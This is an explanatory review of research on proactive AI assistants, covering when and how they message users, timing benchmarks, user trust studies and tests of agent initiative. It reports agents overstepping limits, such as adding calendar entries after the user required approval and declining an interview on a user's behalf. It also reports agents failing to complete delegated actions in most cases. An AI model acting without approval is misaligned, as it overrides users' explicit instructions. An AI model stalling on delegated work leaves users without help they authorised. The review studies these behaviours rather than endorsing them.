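The calculation accounts for how fast a channel is and how much it interrupts the user, but not for who else can see or hear the message. A notification about a visa may appear on a locked phone on a meeting-room table, and other people may overhear a call. Posting the news in a shared workspace reveals the user's travel plans to colleagues.

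Channels also differ in whether the sender can take a message back. An assistant can often delete a workspace post before many people have read it, but it can't withdraw a phone call. Some email programs allow a few seconds to cancel a message before delivering it.

The choice of channel matters most when a message goes out in the user's name. If the assistant texts the user that a slot is open, a mistake wastes their time. If it emails the visa office to accept the slot, the office will reasonably treat the message as the user's own decision. Casey Newton's dot took this kind of action when it declined a radio interview for him.

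Ruling out some channels before comparing the rest is safer than assigning a penalty to each of these risks, because a large enough benefit could outweigh any penalty. An assistant using only penalties might conclude that posting a user's passport details publicly was worthwhile because it would save enough time. The survey *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) similarly describes the choice between silence, asking, helping and acting as a decision problem with constraints. It analyses timing, content and delivery together, and argues that tests of such agents should also cover authorisation, whether actions are reversible, and long-term benefits.

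The long term matters because messages affect one another. A notification with a penalty of 2 when it arrives alone may warrant a much larger penalty as the tenth that day, and a user who turns notifications off will miss the next urgent one. The calculation would miss these effects because it scores each message separately.

Each channel also varies in how disruptive it is. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) summarises earlier research on phone notifications, which found that people's willingness to receive one depends on its content, its sender, what they are doing and how they have responded before. A call about a visa slot is less annoying than a call about a luggage discount, even at the same moment.

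### Voice assistants that speak too often

Voice assistants face the problem in its simplest form, because speaking aloud always interrupts. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *From Reactive to Proactive*, introduce ProVoice-Bench, a test with 1,182 samples that combine recorded speech with information from the user's phone. It has four tasks:

- Intent capture: the model hears a hesitation or a plan in a conversation and offers to do something about it.
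- Fact checking: the model interrupts when someone contradicts information on the user's phone.
- Topic monitoring: the model stays silent until a topic that the user has specified comes up.
- Sound monitoring: the model stays silent until it hears a particular sound, such as an alarm.

The monitoring tasks test whether a model can follow an instruction to wait, while intent capture and fact checking require more initiative. Each task includes recordings in which the model should stay silent. The table shows how often models spoke when they should have (recall) and when they shouldn't have (false positives), as percentages across all four tasks.

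| Model | Recall | False positives | Recall with reasoning | False positives with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-Audio-R1 | 94.1 | 86.6 | 87.6 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 68.7 | 38.2 | 74.2 | 16.9 |
| MiMo-Audio | 49.1 | 25.5 | 74.0 | 28.3 |

Without step-by-step reasoning, Step-Audio-R1 responded on nearly every occasion that called for it, mainly because it spoke almost all the time. Reasoning helped most in fact checking, where it cut Step-Audio-R1's false positives from 96.1 to 8.3 per cent. In sound monitoring, reasoning increased false positives for all three models. Qwen3-Omni, for example, went from responding to 40 per cent of recordings without the specified sound to 68 per cent.

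Qwen3-Omni with reasoning has the lowest false positive rate in the table. Under Horvitz's rule, if a useful interruption helps as much as a needless one harms, the model's interruptions would do more good than harm only if at least 19 per cent of moments called for one. In the home-sensor records from ProactiveStream, about 12 per cent did. If the model's error rates stayed the same there, the user would be better off with an assistant that never interrupted.

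Xu and colleagues also emphasise a gap between deciding when to speak and deciding what to do, but this gap appears small for the best model in their results. Qwen3-Omni with reasoning made the right decision about speaking in 78.7 per cent of samples, and its score fell only to 75.9 per cent when the quality of its response also counted. Most of its lost points therefore came from speaking or staying silent at the wrong time.

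The models are open and have 7 to 33 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the larger models behind ChatGPT or Grok. The conversations are also artificial, since a language model wrote them and speech software read them aloud.

### When to give the next instruction

Larger models have trouble with timing too. *Great! The Next Step Is* (Andrist, Bohus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could detect when a person had completed each step of a practical task, so that an assistant could move on without being asked. The test used recordings of people in mixed-reality headsets following spoken instructions for tasks such as binding a notebook or making a badge. In the original sessions, the assistant gave the next instruction only when the person asked for it.

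They replayed 1,179 steps lasting from 3 seconds to nearly 8 minutes and tested five models in three ways. They asked the model every second whether the step was complete, asked it once at the start how long the step would take, or let it decide how long to wait before checking again. An assistant would move on at the first "yes" or when the predicted time ran out.

The table shows the share of steps in which the assistant would have moved on before the person had completed the step correctly. It also shows how much time the assistant would have saved, as a percentage of what perfect timing would save.

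| Method | Moved on wrongly | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wait: an expert's time for the step | 39.6 | 35.8 |
| Fixed wait: an expert's time plus 10 seconds | 18.7 | 23.6 |
| GPT-5.4, shown an image every second | 20.4 | 32.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, shown video every second | 47.9 | 45.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, choosing when to check again | 11.0 | 31.9 |

Gemini with video answered 82.6 per cent of the individual questions correctly, the highest accuracy of any method, but it would still have moved on wrongly in nearly half the steps. Each step involved about 27 questions on average, and a single mistaken "yes" would trigger the next instruction.

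Waiting for two or three consecutive "yes" answers reduced these errors but could save less time. Letting Gemini choose when to check again gave the best balance between avoiding errors and saving time. It moved on wrongly in far fewer steps than the fixed wait with a 10-second margin and saved more time. Few of the other combinations of model and method beat the fixed waits, which need no model.

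The researchers worked entirely from recordings, so nobody received a premature instruction. Andrist and colleagues argue that error rates this high would mainly frustrate people in a live test. They suggest that an assistant could ask "are you ready?" or wait if the person seemed distracted, but they didn't test either approach. They also left out slower reasoning models, which might judge the steps better but take too long to answer every second.

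### Choosing how a suggestion appears

*Sensible Agent* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google and universities, came closer to testing the choice of channel. They built an assistant for a headset that overlays digital content on the wearer's surroundings. OpenAI's GPT-4o decides what help to offer and how to present it. The assistant can show an icon, ask a yes-or-no question or offer several options, using sound, images or both. In a crowded museum, for instance, it might show a small icon offering information about a painting instead of speaking.

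To guide the model, the researchers asked 40 people what help they would want in everyday situations and how they would like to receive it. In the 937 responses where people wanted help, sound and images together was the most common choice, at only 38 per cent. People often preferred images alone in museums and restaurants, where speech would be awkward. They preferred to be offered several options in unfamiliar places, and yes-or-no questions when they were short of time.

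Few people kept to one format as the circumstances changed. The researchers counted only 23 cases in which a person chose the same format in at least 80 per cent of an activity's situations. They give this as 23 out of 240, but the right total is probably 120, because each person rated only three of the six activities. With either total, a single saved preference would often have been wrong.

Ten people from the researchers' organisation then compared Sensible Agent with a voice assistant that responded only to spoken requests. They rated Sensible Agent's mental demand at 21 out of 100, compared with 65 for the voice assistant, and preferred Sensible Agent, rating it 6.0 on a seven-point preference scale, compared with 3.8. But it was slower, taking about 29 seconds per interaction instead of 16, because people had to respond to a suggestion before getting an answer.

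These results don't show whether choosing the format helped, because Sensible Agent also saved people from having to think of a request, and the study had no version that made suggestions in a fixed format. An experimenter triggered each suggestion, so the system didn't choose its own timing. All its formats reached the same person immediately on the same headset, whereas an assistant's choice between an email and a call also affects how long the user waits.

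No published test appears to let a language model choose freely among email, notifications, texts and calls, though a brief search could have missed one. The best-known simulated environments give the agent one way to reach its user. In *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), an agent looking for ways to help can read information but must end its turn by waiting or messaging the user. Gaia2, by Froger and colleagues, has three settings that control which events the agent is notified about, but the agent reports to the user through a single messaging tool. In *ProAgentBench*, the agent chooses the text of its suggestion but not the channel.

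These tests don't penalize an agent for calling about something trivial or emailing about something urgent. Dots already make such choices for real users, but none of the published accounts described earlier measures how often they choose well.

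## How much initiative do people accept?

An assistant can notice a real need and do the work correctly but still annoy its user by working at a bad moment or doing more than the user allowed. Oh and colleagues built a test that scores these faults separately, then asked 30 people how they would react to them. Other researchers have studied people writing code or prose with assistants that made unrequested suggestions. People in these studies accepted a good deal of initiative if they could easily ignore it and the assistant asked first when told to.

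### Proactivity-Gym

The test, Proactivity-Gym, has ten hand-written scenarios on subjects such as travel, research, shopping and health. Each covers 7 to 10 simulated days. The agent works with simulated apps, a clock and a simulated user, and its actions affect what happens later. In the scenario with the shopper Jordan, for example, a delivery problem comes up only if the agent orders the monitor.

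Like Jordan, every user comes in three versions, which differ in how much the agent may do without approval. A language model writes the user's replies, but fixed rules determine what the user approves, so an agent can't persuade the user to grant extra permission.

Oh and colleagues tested nine models in two or three harnesses each, which made 23 combinations. Each combination went through every scenario three times with each version of the user, for a total of 90 runs. They took four measurements:

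- **Task capability** (0 to 100) covers whether the agent meets requests, notices unstated needs and does useful work. Code checks concrete requirements, and two language models judge the quality.
- **Timing**, which they call temporal allocation, is the percentage of runs in which the agent puts the more urgent of two competing tasks first and explicitly postpones the other.
- **Depth agreement** is the percentage of tasks in which the agent goes as far alone as that user wants.
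- **Judged trust** (1 to 5) is the same two models' estimate of how far the user would trust the agent.

Jordan's scenario tests timing on Tuesday morning, when Jordan has 20 minutes on the phone. Reviewing the monitor purchase takes 10 minutes and discussing a warranty takes 20, so there isn't time for both. Orders close at noon, but Jordan can add the warranty within 30 days. A good agent reviews the purchase and moves the warranty discussion to Sunday.

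The table shows the two largest models from each company or model family, averaged across harnesses.

| Model | Task capability | Timing (%) | Depth agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.1 | 51.7 | 52.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.0 | 16.7 | 50.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.7 | 17.8 | 51.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 45.6 | 10.8 | 46.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44.5 | 3.7 | 46.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 43.9 | 6.3 | 47.0 |
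| Qwen 3.5 9B | 39.8 | 2.4 | 45.3 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 22.4 | 0.9 | 38.9 |

Every model except Opus 5 averaged below 20 per cent on timing, although Sol reached 25.6 per cent in OpenClaw. The harness also made a large difference for Opus 5, which scored 41.1 per cent in Claude Code and 62.2 per cent in OpenClaw.

The timing scores are low mainly because agents rarely said that the other task would wait. On average, they attended to the urgent task immediately in 44 per cent of runs but explicitly postponed the other in only 11 per cent. An agent that reviewed Jordan's purchase and never mentioned the warranty scored zero, even though it had made the right choice.

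This rule is strict, but silence may mean that the agent has forgotten the warranty. Oh and colleagues also scored whether the agent had a workable plan for returning to the postponed task. Opus 5 averaged 51 out of 100, and no other model averaged more than 16. An agent without such a plan would also struggle with the visa check, which depends on returning to an unfinished task.

The two judges' ratings of timing often differed. The agent put the right task first in 57 per cent of runs according to Gemini 3.8 Flash, but in 31 per cent according to Qwen 3.8. Their rankings of the combinations were nearly the same, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

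The researchers disabled reasoning in the main runs, which probably lowered the scores. When they let Sol reason at its highest setting in Codex, its capability score rose from 50.0 to 58.9 and its timing score from 10.0 to 17.2 per cent. Depth agreement rose only from 51 to 54 per cent. The researchers didn't report a similar test for Opus 5.

### Agents that do too little

In ProEvent, models often acted when no action was needed. But in Proactivity-Gym, when the user had delegated an action, agents ended the task without a valid attempt to carry it out in 77 per cent of cases, and even Opus 5 did so in 46 per cent. So the Jordan who lets the agent place the order might still have to approve it, or might miss the noon deadline.

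Some of these agents may have missed the need, so the figures don't measure caution alone. Depth agreement was higher for users who preferred to review the work than for those who delegated it. A developer who made every agent ask more often would probably please users who like to review and annoy those who delegate.

The judges' trust ratings largely failed to reflect this problem. Opus 5 received an average of 4.25 out of 5, though it chose the right depth only about half the time. Across all runs, judged trust correlated at 0.70 with capability but only 0.23 with depth agreement. A developer who used these model judges in place of real users could therefore conclude that an agent was trustworthy when it often ignored what its users had delegated.

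### Help now or help overnight

Oh and colleagues' human study suggests that people care more about depth and timing than these judges do. The 30 participants were 24 students and 6 working professionals, and 26 had used agents such as Codex. They read 14 scenarios, mostly adapted from Proactivity-Gym, and answered as if they were the user.

Three scenarios tested timing. In one, the user is finishing a job application with the help of an AI service. The application needs 8 points of usage, and the user has 10 left. The agent could use 6 points now to write up the user's work history for the next application, but the user would then have to finish the current one by hand. Or it could wait until the allowance renews overnight and have the write-up ready at 7 a.m.

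Participants accepted correct help in 26.7 per cent of responses when it competed with their current work, and in about 94 per cent when it was done overnight. In 97.8 per cent of responses, they said they would use overnight work that contained errors, and they were willing to spend an average of 20 minutes correcting it.

The gap between 26.7 and 97.8 per cent is hard to interpret because the two choices had different consequences. Accepting immediate help meant harming a more urgent task, so most people could be expected to refuse. The alternative to the flawed overnight work was making the material from scratch, so even a rough draft could save time.

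In a milder comparison, closer to an ordinary interruption, immediate help needed only a 10-minute review and didn't threaten the user's deadlines or resources, but 64.4 per cent of responses still favoured overnight work. One participant who preferred immediate help wanted to be able to correct the agent if it went in the wrong direction.

### A correct calendar entry that cost trust

The study tested how trust changes by having participants read four simulated week-long histories and rate the agent after Days 2, 4 and 7. In one history, the user is taking a language class and keeps putting off revision. The agent can book 15-minute review sessions and set reminders, but on Day 1 the user tells it to always ask before adding either.

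On Day 2, the agent proposes a session on phrases for ordering in a café, waits for approval and then adds it. The user repeats the instruction on Day 3. On Day 4, the agent adds a session on asking for directions, with a reminder ten minutes before, and tells the user afterwards. The slot was free, the entry is correct and the user can delete it.

Such actions still reduced trust. Across the histories, average trust fell by 1.86 points on a five-point scale when the agent handled one task as the user wanted and the next one differently. It rose by 1.27 points when the agent went back to doing what the user wanted. In histories where the agent did what the user wanted, then didn't, then did again, trust ended one point lower than it started (3.43, down from 4.43), even though participants rated the last action as highly appropriate (4.71).

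In the language-class example, the agent broke a rule the user had repeated a day earlier, so participants may have been reacting more to disobedience than to initiative. The study doesn't show how much trust an agent would lose by adding the same entry for a user who had never mentioned approval, which is closer to the visa assistant's situation.

Trust also fell when the agent kept asking after the user had told it to go ahead, and one participant stopped trusting an agent for this reason. But another set of comparisons showed that people forgave needless questions more easily than unapproved actions. In one comparison, one agent added a review session with complete notes but without the required approval, while the other asked first but left out the meaning of one phrase.

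When the user had required approval, participants chose the agent that asked first in 68.3 per cent of comparisons, even though its work was incomplete. When the user had delegated the action, participants in 85.0 per cent of comparisons preferred an agent that asked unnecessarily but completed the work to one that went ahead but left the work incomplete.

Participants mostly judged the agents by the imagined user's instructions rather than their own tastes. When the content was equally good, they chose the agent that followed the instructions in 86 per cent of cases where they shared the user's preference and 91 per cent where they didn't.

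The study is small, and its participants were unusually familiar with AI, using language models at least four days a week. They spent less than an hour reading about a week of events, and no agent handled their own calendars or money. The survey also reminded them of their earlier trust rating when asking for a new one, which may have encouraged them to report a change. It is therefore uncertain how much trust fell and how long the fall would last in real use.

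### Assistants that people used

Experiments with working software avoid some of these problems. *Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compared an ordinary programming chatbot with versions that also offered suggestions as people worked. *Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that could also edit the code without being asked.

Two later studies followed people doing their own work. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested suggestions about code quality in an editor made by JetBrains, where two of the researchers work. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (Zhang, Davis and colleagues, 2026), people could create AI "partners" that raised ideas and questions beside a draft.

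| Study | People and setting | Comparison | Effect on the work | Response to interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 65 students; 40 minutes of set coding tasks | A chatbot that only answered and couldn't see the code | 12 to 18% more test cases passed | 80 to 90% preferred suggestions; 47% when they came often |
| Pu and colleagues | 18 students; three set coding tasks | The same assistant, answering only on request | No significant difference in completion time | Disruption rated 3.8 or 4.6 out of 7, compared with 1.6 |
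| Kuo and colleagues | 15 professional developers; five days of their own work | Help the developers requested | 45 seconds to interpret a suggestion, compared with 101 | 52% engagement after saving a finished change; 62% dismissal in mid-task |
| Zhang and colleagues | 16 employees of a software company; a week of their own writing | None | Quality not measured | 58% of suggestions ignored |

Chen and colleagues have the best evidence that suggestions improve the work, but their proactive versions could read the participant's code, while the ordinary chatbot could not. One participant called the chatbot "pretty useless" because it lacked this context. This difference seriously weakens the comparison, because some or all of the gain could have come from access to the code, which an assistant can have without taking any initiative.

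Pu and colleagues made a closer comparison, using the same model and basic instructions in all three versions of the assistant. When the assistant took the initiative, participants needed about 19 seconds to make sense of each response, compared with 34.5 seconds when it did not. They finished their tasks no faster, though, perhaps because they had more messages to read.

The developers in Kuo and colleagues' study also interpreted unrequested suggestions faster than help they had requested. But they could dismiss suggestions that looked unhelpful, so the ones they read may have been easier to understand. The researchers used usage logs and surveys to measure how developers responded, but did not measure whether their code improved.

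### The right moment and the right form

A pause in typing turned out to be a poor sign that someone wants help. Several of Pu and colleagues' participants said they were usually thinking through a problem when they stopped typing. Writers in Zhang and colleagues' study ignored 64 per cent of the suggestions that followed a pause, but only 35 per cent of those that appeared after they selected text.

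Programmers were more receptive to suggestions when they had just finished something. In Kuo and colleagues' study, developers engaged with about half of the suggestions that followed a commit, the step at which a programmer records a finished set of changes. They dismissed 62 per cent of the suggestions made just after they had rejected an edit by the AI.

In keeping with Horvitz's threshold, *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) describes a system that withholds suggestions while a developer is typing fast or making many corrections. Bui and Evangelopoulos cite a two-month trial of another system that used feedback to delay code suggestions. The share of suggestions developers accepted rose from 4.9 to 18.6 per cent, still less than a fifth, and the system made 75 per cent fewer wasted calls to the model.

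The form of a suggestion can matter as much as its timing. In Zhang and colleagues' study, partners offered 1,100 suggestions over 66 writing sessions that averaged 17 minutes, or about one a minute. The writers still rated the suggestions 8.1 out of 10 for helpfulness and 7.9 for timeliness. Each suggestion first appeared as a small tag beside the draft, which faded away after 15 seconds if the writer kept typing.

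Participants in Chen and colleagues' study were less tolerant of frequent suggestions in the chat window. One version waited as little as 5 seconds between sets of suggestions instead of 20, and showed five at a time instead of three. It still improved test results, but only 47 per cent of participants preferred it to the ordinary chatbot. The two studies differ in too many ways to show how much difference the fading tag made, but a text message or phone call can't disappear as easily as the tag does.

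Showing what the assistant is doing can also help. In one version of Pu and colleagues' assistant, a moving cursor showed where the AI was working, and conversations appeared beside the relevant code. Eight participants said this visible presence made them more aware of the assistant's actions. Participants rated this version less disruptive on average (3.8 compared with 4.6), but the difference could be due to chance, and some found the cursor distracting.

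### The case for more initiative

An assistant that waits for questions is of limited use to people who don't know what to ask. A writer in Zhang and colleagues' study said, "sometimes it's like I don't even know what question to ask." A programmer in Chen and colleagues' study had the same trouble with the ordinary chatbot.

There is also some evidence from what people did. Chen and colleagues told participants to write tests for their code. On the tasks where the researchers checked, only 13 per cent of the code written with the ordinary chatbot included tests, compared with 33 per cent with proactive help. The suggestions may have reminded people to write tests, although the chatbot's lack of access to the code complicates this result too.

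Suggestions can also supply connections that people might not have looked for. A software engineer in Zhang and colleagues' study was writing about a memory leak when a partner linked it to the behaviour of a database. He had never connected the two, and said the suggestion became "kind of my idea".

The partners phrased their suggestions as questions, which most writers liked because the decision remained theirs. But a question is little help to someone who lacks the knowledge to answer it. One writer said, "you actually have to tell me what I missed." Similarly, a visa assistant that asked "Have you thought about entry requirements?" would be little help to a user who didn't know they needed a visa.

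### The case for less

Every suggestion takes time to assess, and a badly timed one can break someone's concentration. Bui and Evangelopoulos cite research in which developers interrupted while fixing bugs needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover, and those interrupted while working on architecture or security needed 30 to 60 minutes. If each suggestion saves 15 seconds of reading, one 10-minute recovery cancels the time saved by 40 suggestions.

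The disruptions Pu and colleagues recorded must usually have been much shorter, because the average task took 17 minutes. Of the assistant's 398 unrequested actions, participants engaged usefully with 53 per cent, ignored or missed 35 per cent and found 12 per cent disruptive. Whether that is a good result depends on how much each disruption harms the work. A short set task can't show that for a developer deep in a difficult problem.

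Losing control may be a more lasting problem. Half of the participants in Pu and colleagues' study came to rely on the assistant to write the code while they observed and reviewed it. Some liked being able to concentrate on the overall design. Others worried that they no longer understood their own programs well enough to maintain them, and one said, "the more proactivity there was, the less ownership I felt."

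Writers had similar concerns about letting a partner change the draft. They allowed it after 22 per cent of suggestions and often found it useful, keeping 84 per cent of the resulting text. But several warned that people could rely on this option too much and explore fewer ideas of their own if it were offered every time.

*Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) suggests that people may resist unrequested help because it can imply that they aren't competent or independent enough to manage alone, especially on a task tied to their identity. On this account, a professional writer might resent unrequested edits more than unrequested checks for visa appointments, because writing is part of their identity.

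There is less direct evidence of notification fatigue. Chen and colleagues showed that people can tire of frequent suggestions within a 20-minute session, but the writers in Zhang and colleagues' study became more satisfied over the week. Those writers had chosen their partners' roles and timing and received $140 for taking part, so they may have been more patient than ordinary users. The trial of delayed code suggestions lasted two months, but acceptance rates don't show whether people were tiring of the suggestions they rejected.

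On balance, these studies give more support to background work and suggestions that people can ignore than to frequent interruptions or unapproved changes. Users should find the visa assistant's repeated checks easy to accept because they don't have to do anything until a slot opens. Booking the slot without approval is much riskier, even if the assistant chooses a suitable date. None of the studies tested this kind of monitoring, though, so people could react differently when the help concerns a question they asked two days earlier.

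People also disagree about when they want help. Three programmers in Pu and colleagues' study welcomed help after an error, while two others feared it would complicate their debugging. One person's wishes also change with the task. The writers in Zhang and colleagues' study created 54 partners in a week and used about two-thirds of them in only one session.

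## What does this behaviour show about agency?

When the visa assistant texts its user two days after answering a single question, an onlooker could explain the text in three ways.

One explanation is that the model's configuration produced the follow-up. The harness included a scheduling tool and possibly an instruction to follow up whenever an answer could change. With both, any capable model would have done much the same. If this is right, removing the instruction or the tool should stop the follow-up, and replacing the model with another capable one should make little difference.

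Another possible explanation is that training gave this model a disposition to treat such questions as unfinished. If so, it should also follow up when given differently worded instructions and other tools, and different models in the same harness should follow up at different rates.

The third explanation is attribution, in which the model produced a plausible next step and the onlooker supplied the purpose, perhaps by thinking that the assistant was worried about the trip. If so, people's descriptions of the text should depend on what they believe about the system, even when its behaviour is the same. Repeated runs might also show no link between the follow-ups and what users need.

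All three explanations can apply to the same episode. A harness can give the model an opportunity to act, a trained tendency can determine what it does with that opportunity, and an observer can still attribute more agency to the model than either of these shows.

### Twelve code repositories and ten builders

In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) studied configuration and attribution together in AI companions, agents that people treat as friends or partners. They first read the code, prompts and default settings of twelve open-source projects. Four were companions, four were assistants (including OpenClaw), one was both (Letta Code), and three add memory or wake-ups to existing systems.

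In both the companions and the assistants, code creates an occasion to act and the model chooses what to do. A companion called pulse wakes its model on a timer and lets it explore, create, contact the user or rest. Even if the model rests, pulse saves a short note and shows it to the model at later wake-ups, so the agent may later tell the user that it rested. Sentient, an assistant, uses idle time to merge duplicate records and resolve contradictions in what it has stored about the user.

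An unrequested message from an assistant also had to be useful, whereas a companion could write for the sake of the relationship. The instructions for Miru, a companion, include a long silence as a reason to send a light greeting. GAIA, an assistant, has instructions to act unasked only on explicit reminders and tracked tasks, not on intentions the user merely mentioned. A model that followed these instructions would probably not act on the visa question, however well it understood the need.

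For the second study, the researchers interviewed ten people who had built or modified their own companions. All were women aged 19 to 37, nine described their agents as romantic partners, and six had no programming experience when they started. They understood how their agents worked but still saw them as making their own choices. One participant had mentioned in passing that she regretted not attending a certain school. After a scheduled wake-up, her agent searched the school's website. She knew she had programmed the wake-up, but she called the search "something he decided at that moment".

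These beliefs affected how people set up their agents. One participant deleted much of her system prompt after her agent called it too controlling. The woman whose agent had looked up the school worked hard to connect an email tool so that the agent could write to pen pals without her reading the letters. Both women left more choices to their agents because they saw them as independent, which probably made the agents look even more independent.

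Feng and colleagues conclude that users perceive autonomy where the configuration leaves a choice open. They have good evidence that these systems leave choices open and that these users perceive autonomy, but less evidence connecting the two. They read the code without running it, so they know which options pulse gives its model but not which ones the model chooses. They didn't verify the participants' accounts of their own systems, and people in love with their agents may see choice more readily than people using an office assistant.

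The clearest distinction between the wake-up and the choice also comes from a single participant. The interviewers had asked about moments that people found moving or surprising, and a search for a half-forgotten school is easy to remember. Participants would rarely mention wake-ups after which the agent did something dull.

### Agents left without a task

Interviews can't show why the model chose the school. Some researchers have looked for dispositions by giving agents no task and recording what they do. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, o3, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had three runs of ten cycles. At the end of each cycle, the agent wrote a note to itself, and the harness called it again with the full history. The agent could save memories and send messages to a human operator, who normally wrote only in reply.

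Three patterns emerged from the 18 runs:

- In seven runs, the agent set itself a project. One o3 agent devised an algorithm based on ants that leave "negative pheromones" as warnings, wrote code for it and looked for bugs, although it had no means of running the code.
- In four, the agent experimented on its own behaviour. A Gemini agent predicted its first action in the next cycle and got it wrong.
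- In seven, the agent developed philosophical ideas about its own nature.

All the GPT-5 and o3 agents chose projects and all the Opus agents chose philosophy, while Grok followed each pattern once.

The prompt gave these agents a good deal of direction. It described the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and added, "you must proactively choose what to explore," which left little room for doing nothing. It also said that the agent existed in cycles and that each response was a private note to itself, which made memory and identity natural subjects to write about. In one Gemini run, the operator told the agent that the purpose was to see what emerges when an agent is free, and the agent then chose "emergence" as its first subject.

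The prompt could therefore explain why every agent was busy and why so many were introspective. It can't explain why o3 built things while Opus philosophised, since both received the same text. That difference is evidence that the models have different dispositions, but it comes from only three runs per model. Szeider also set the models' randomness at or near zero, which tends to make repeated runs alike.

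In a much larger successor, *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026), agents mostly did nothing useful. The study placed ten models, many of them small or old by then, in four invented public-service workplaces, including a hospital planning its ward staffing and a city dividing up a budget. The files contained problems that an attentive employee might take up, such as pending reviews and gaps in the records. The files changed only if the agent changed them.

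The researchers used three open-ended prompts, the loosest being "Do what you want." Across 1,800 runs of up to 50 turns, agents read the workplace records in 97 per cent of runs but produced a file or set themselves a task in only 19 per cent. When the researchers asked for a summary of the files in a fourth prompt, agents produced something in 86 per cent of runs.

In about a third of the open-ended runs, the agent said it needed an instruction. The harness gave it no way to ask for one, so the study may count runs as inaction where a real assistant would have asked a sensible question. But the low rate of initiative suggests that waking most of these models and letting them choose what to do is not enough to make them take on work.

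Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4. It was active in all three of Szeider's runs, but it produced something in only 32 per cent of its open-ended runs in the invented workplaces, and in 11 per cent when the folder had no workplace records. The tools and measures differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the activity Szeider saw came from his prompt.

Behaviour varied more between models than between prompts. In the open-ended runs, Gemma 3 12B never produced anything, while Apertus 8B produced something in 90 per cent. But this high activity was not always useful, because in 52 per cent of its runs Apertus wrote only boilerplate, such as very short or generic files.

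Kozachek and Srivastava also tried a prompt closer to a standing permission: "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." Nine of the models produced something in 19 per cent of these runs, compared with 17 per cent under the open-ended prompts, but worked on one of the planted problems in only 3 per cent of them.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had replaced Sonnet 4, worked on one in 87 per cent of its runs, though in 35 per cent it wrote a file that contradicted the records. The high rate looks like a strong disposition to take up work, but some of the difference from the other models could come from the software, because the researchers ran only Sonnet 4.5 through Claude Code's command-line program.

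Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave 16 models minimal inputs with no topic and collected 256,000 outputs. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote mainly about programming and mathematics, while Qwen models often produced multiple-choice questions. Training must account for most of these preferences, because the inputs contained so little that could have caused them. But preferring certain topics is very different from noticing that someone still needs a visa.

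### What happened when researchers removed a restraint

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on a modified version of OpenClaw for about twelve weeks. The agents had no assigned task, but each had a budget and was supposed to keep itself running. The researchers counted a message on Discord as spontaneous if nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes. At first, almost all the agents' messages were replies.

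OpenClaw's standard prompt described the agent as a personal assistant with "no independent goals" and discouraged it from speaking when idle. In late April the researchers removed this text and described the agents as "artificial life, living in the real world". Spontaneous messages then rose steeply and became most of the total.

Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the new prompt from that of other changes made during the run. The new prompt also came close to inviting the models to speak, where the old one had restrained them, so the rise in spontaneous messages doesn't show that the models had been inclined to speak all along. A message could also count as spontaneous even if it followed a scheduled wake-up. The results suggest that configuration has a large effect, but they are weak evidence about the models' dispositions.

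### Tests that could separate the explanations

An agent that receives no instructions at the moment it acts can seem to show more initiative than it does. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an overnight session that began when the user had been away for more than 30 minutes. The agent received no explicit task after that, but chose its work from built-in routines for patrolling and self-improvement. Anyone who saw only the night's log could easily have mistaken these routines for the model's own idea.

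A better test changes one part of the system at a time. The table applies four such changes to the visa assistant.

| Change | Result that favours configuration | Result that favours disposition |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the wake-up | The assistant reports no slots and drops the subject | It says that it can't check later and suggests when to ask again |
| Delete the line that invites follow-ups | Follow-ups become rare | They continue at nearly the same rate |
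| Replace the scheduler with a calendar | The assistant arranges nothing | It adds a reminder to check the page |
| Swap the model | The new model follows up about as often | The rate changes markedly |

Removing the wake-up prevents the later check whichever explanation is correct, so the evidence to distinguish between the explanations has to come from what the assistant says in the first conversation. A scheduler's description may also encourage the model to use the scheduler. Researchers would need to keep that encouragement out of the calendar's description, or they would be testing the effect of another prompt.

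Deleting one line once isn't enough either, because small changes of wording can matter. When Kozachek and Srivastava reworded their open-ended prompts, the share of runs in which Llama 3.1 8B produced something ranged from 30 to 100 per cent. The rewording had much less effect on what the model wrote, which was boilerplate every time.

Swapping models on ordinary tasks has already produced some evidence. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 27,803 records of agents at work, covering 80 models and 50 harnesses. After adjusting for task and harness, it found that 79 of 318 measured features still distinguished models consistently. The standard was modest, since a feature could qualify even if the choice of model explained only a tenth of the remaining variation. The paper's traits, such as planning more or talking more, also don't measure initiative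 directly.

*AgentHabit* (2026) profiles agents on 86 everyday tasks and reports that a model's profile stays recognisable across entirely different sets of tasks. Prompts easily changed some habits, possibly including asking questions or searching the web, but barely changed others. A researcher therefore can't assume that instructions will affect an agent's tendency to follow up in the same way they affect its other habits.

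Every comparison needs repeated runs. If an assistant follows up in the only run observed, its true follow-up rate could be as low as 5 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Ten follow-ups in ten runs would raise that lower limit to about 74 per cent.

Researchers should also test combinations, since deleting a line may affect one model and not another. Two models, two prompts and two sets of tools make eight combinations, and running each one 50 times makes 400 runs. Kozachek and Srivastava paid about five cents a run, so this would cost about $20, though larger models would cost more.

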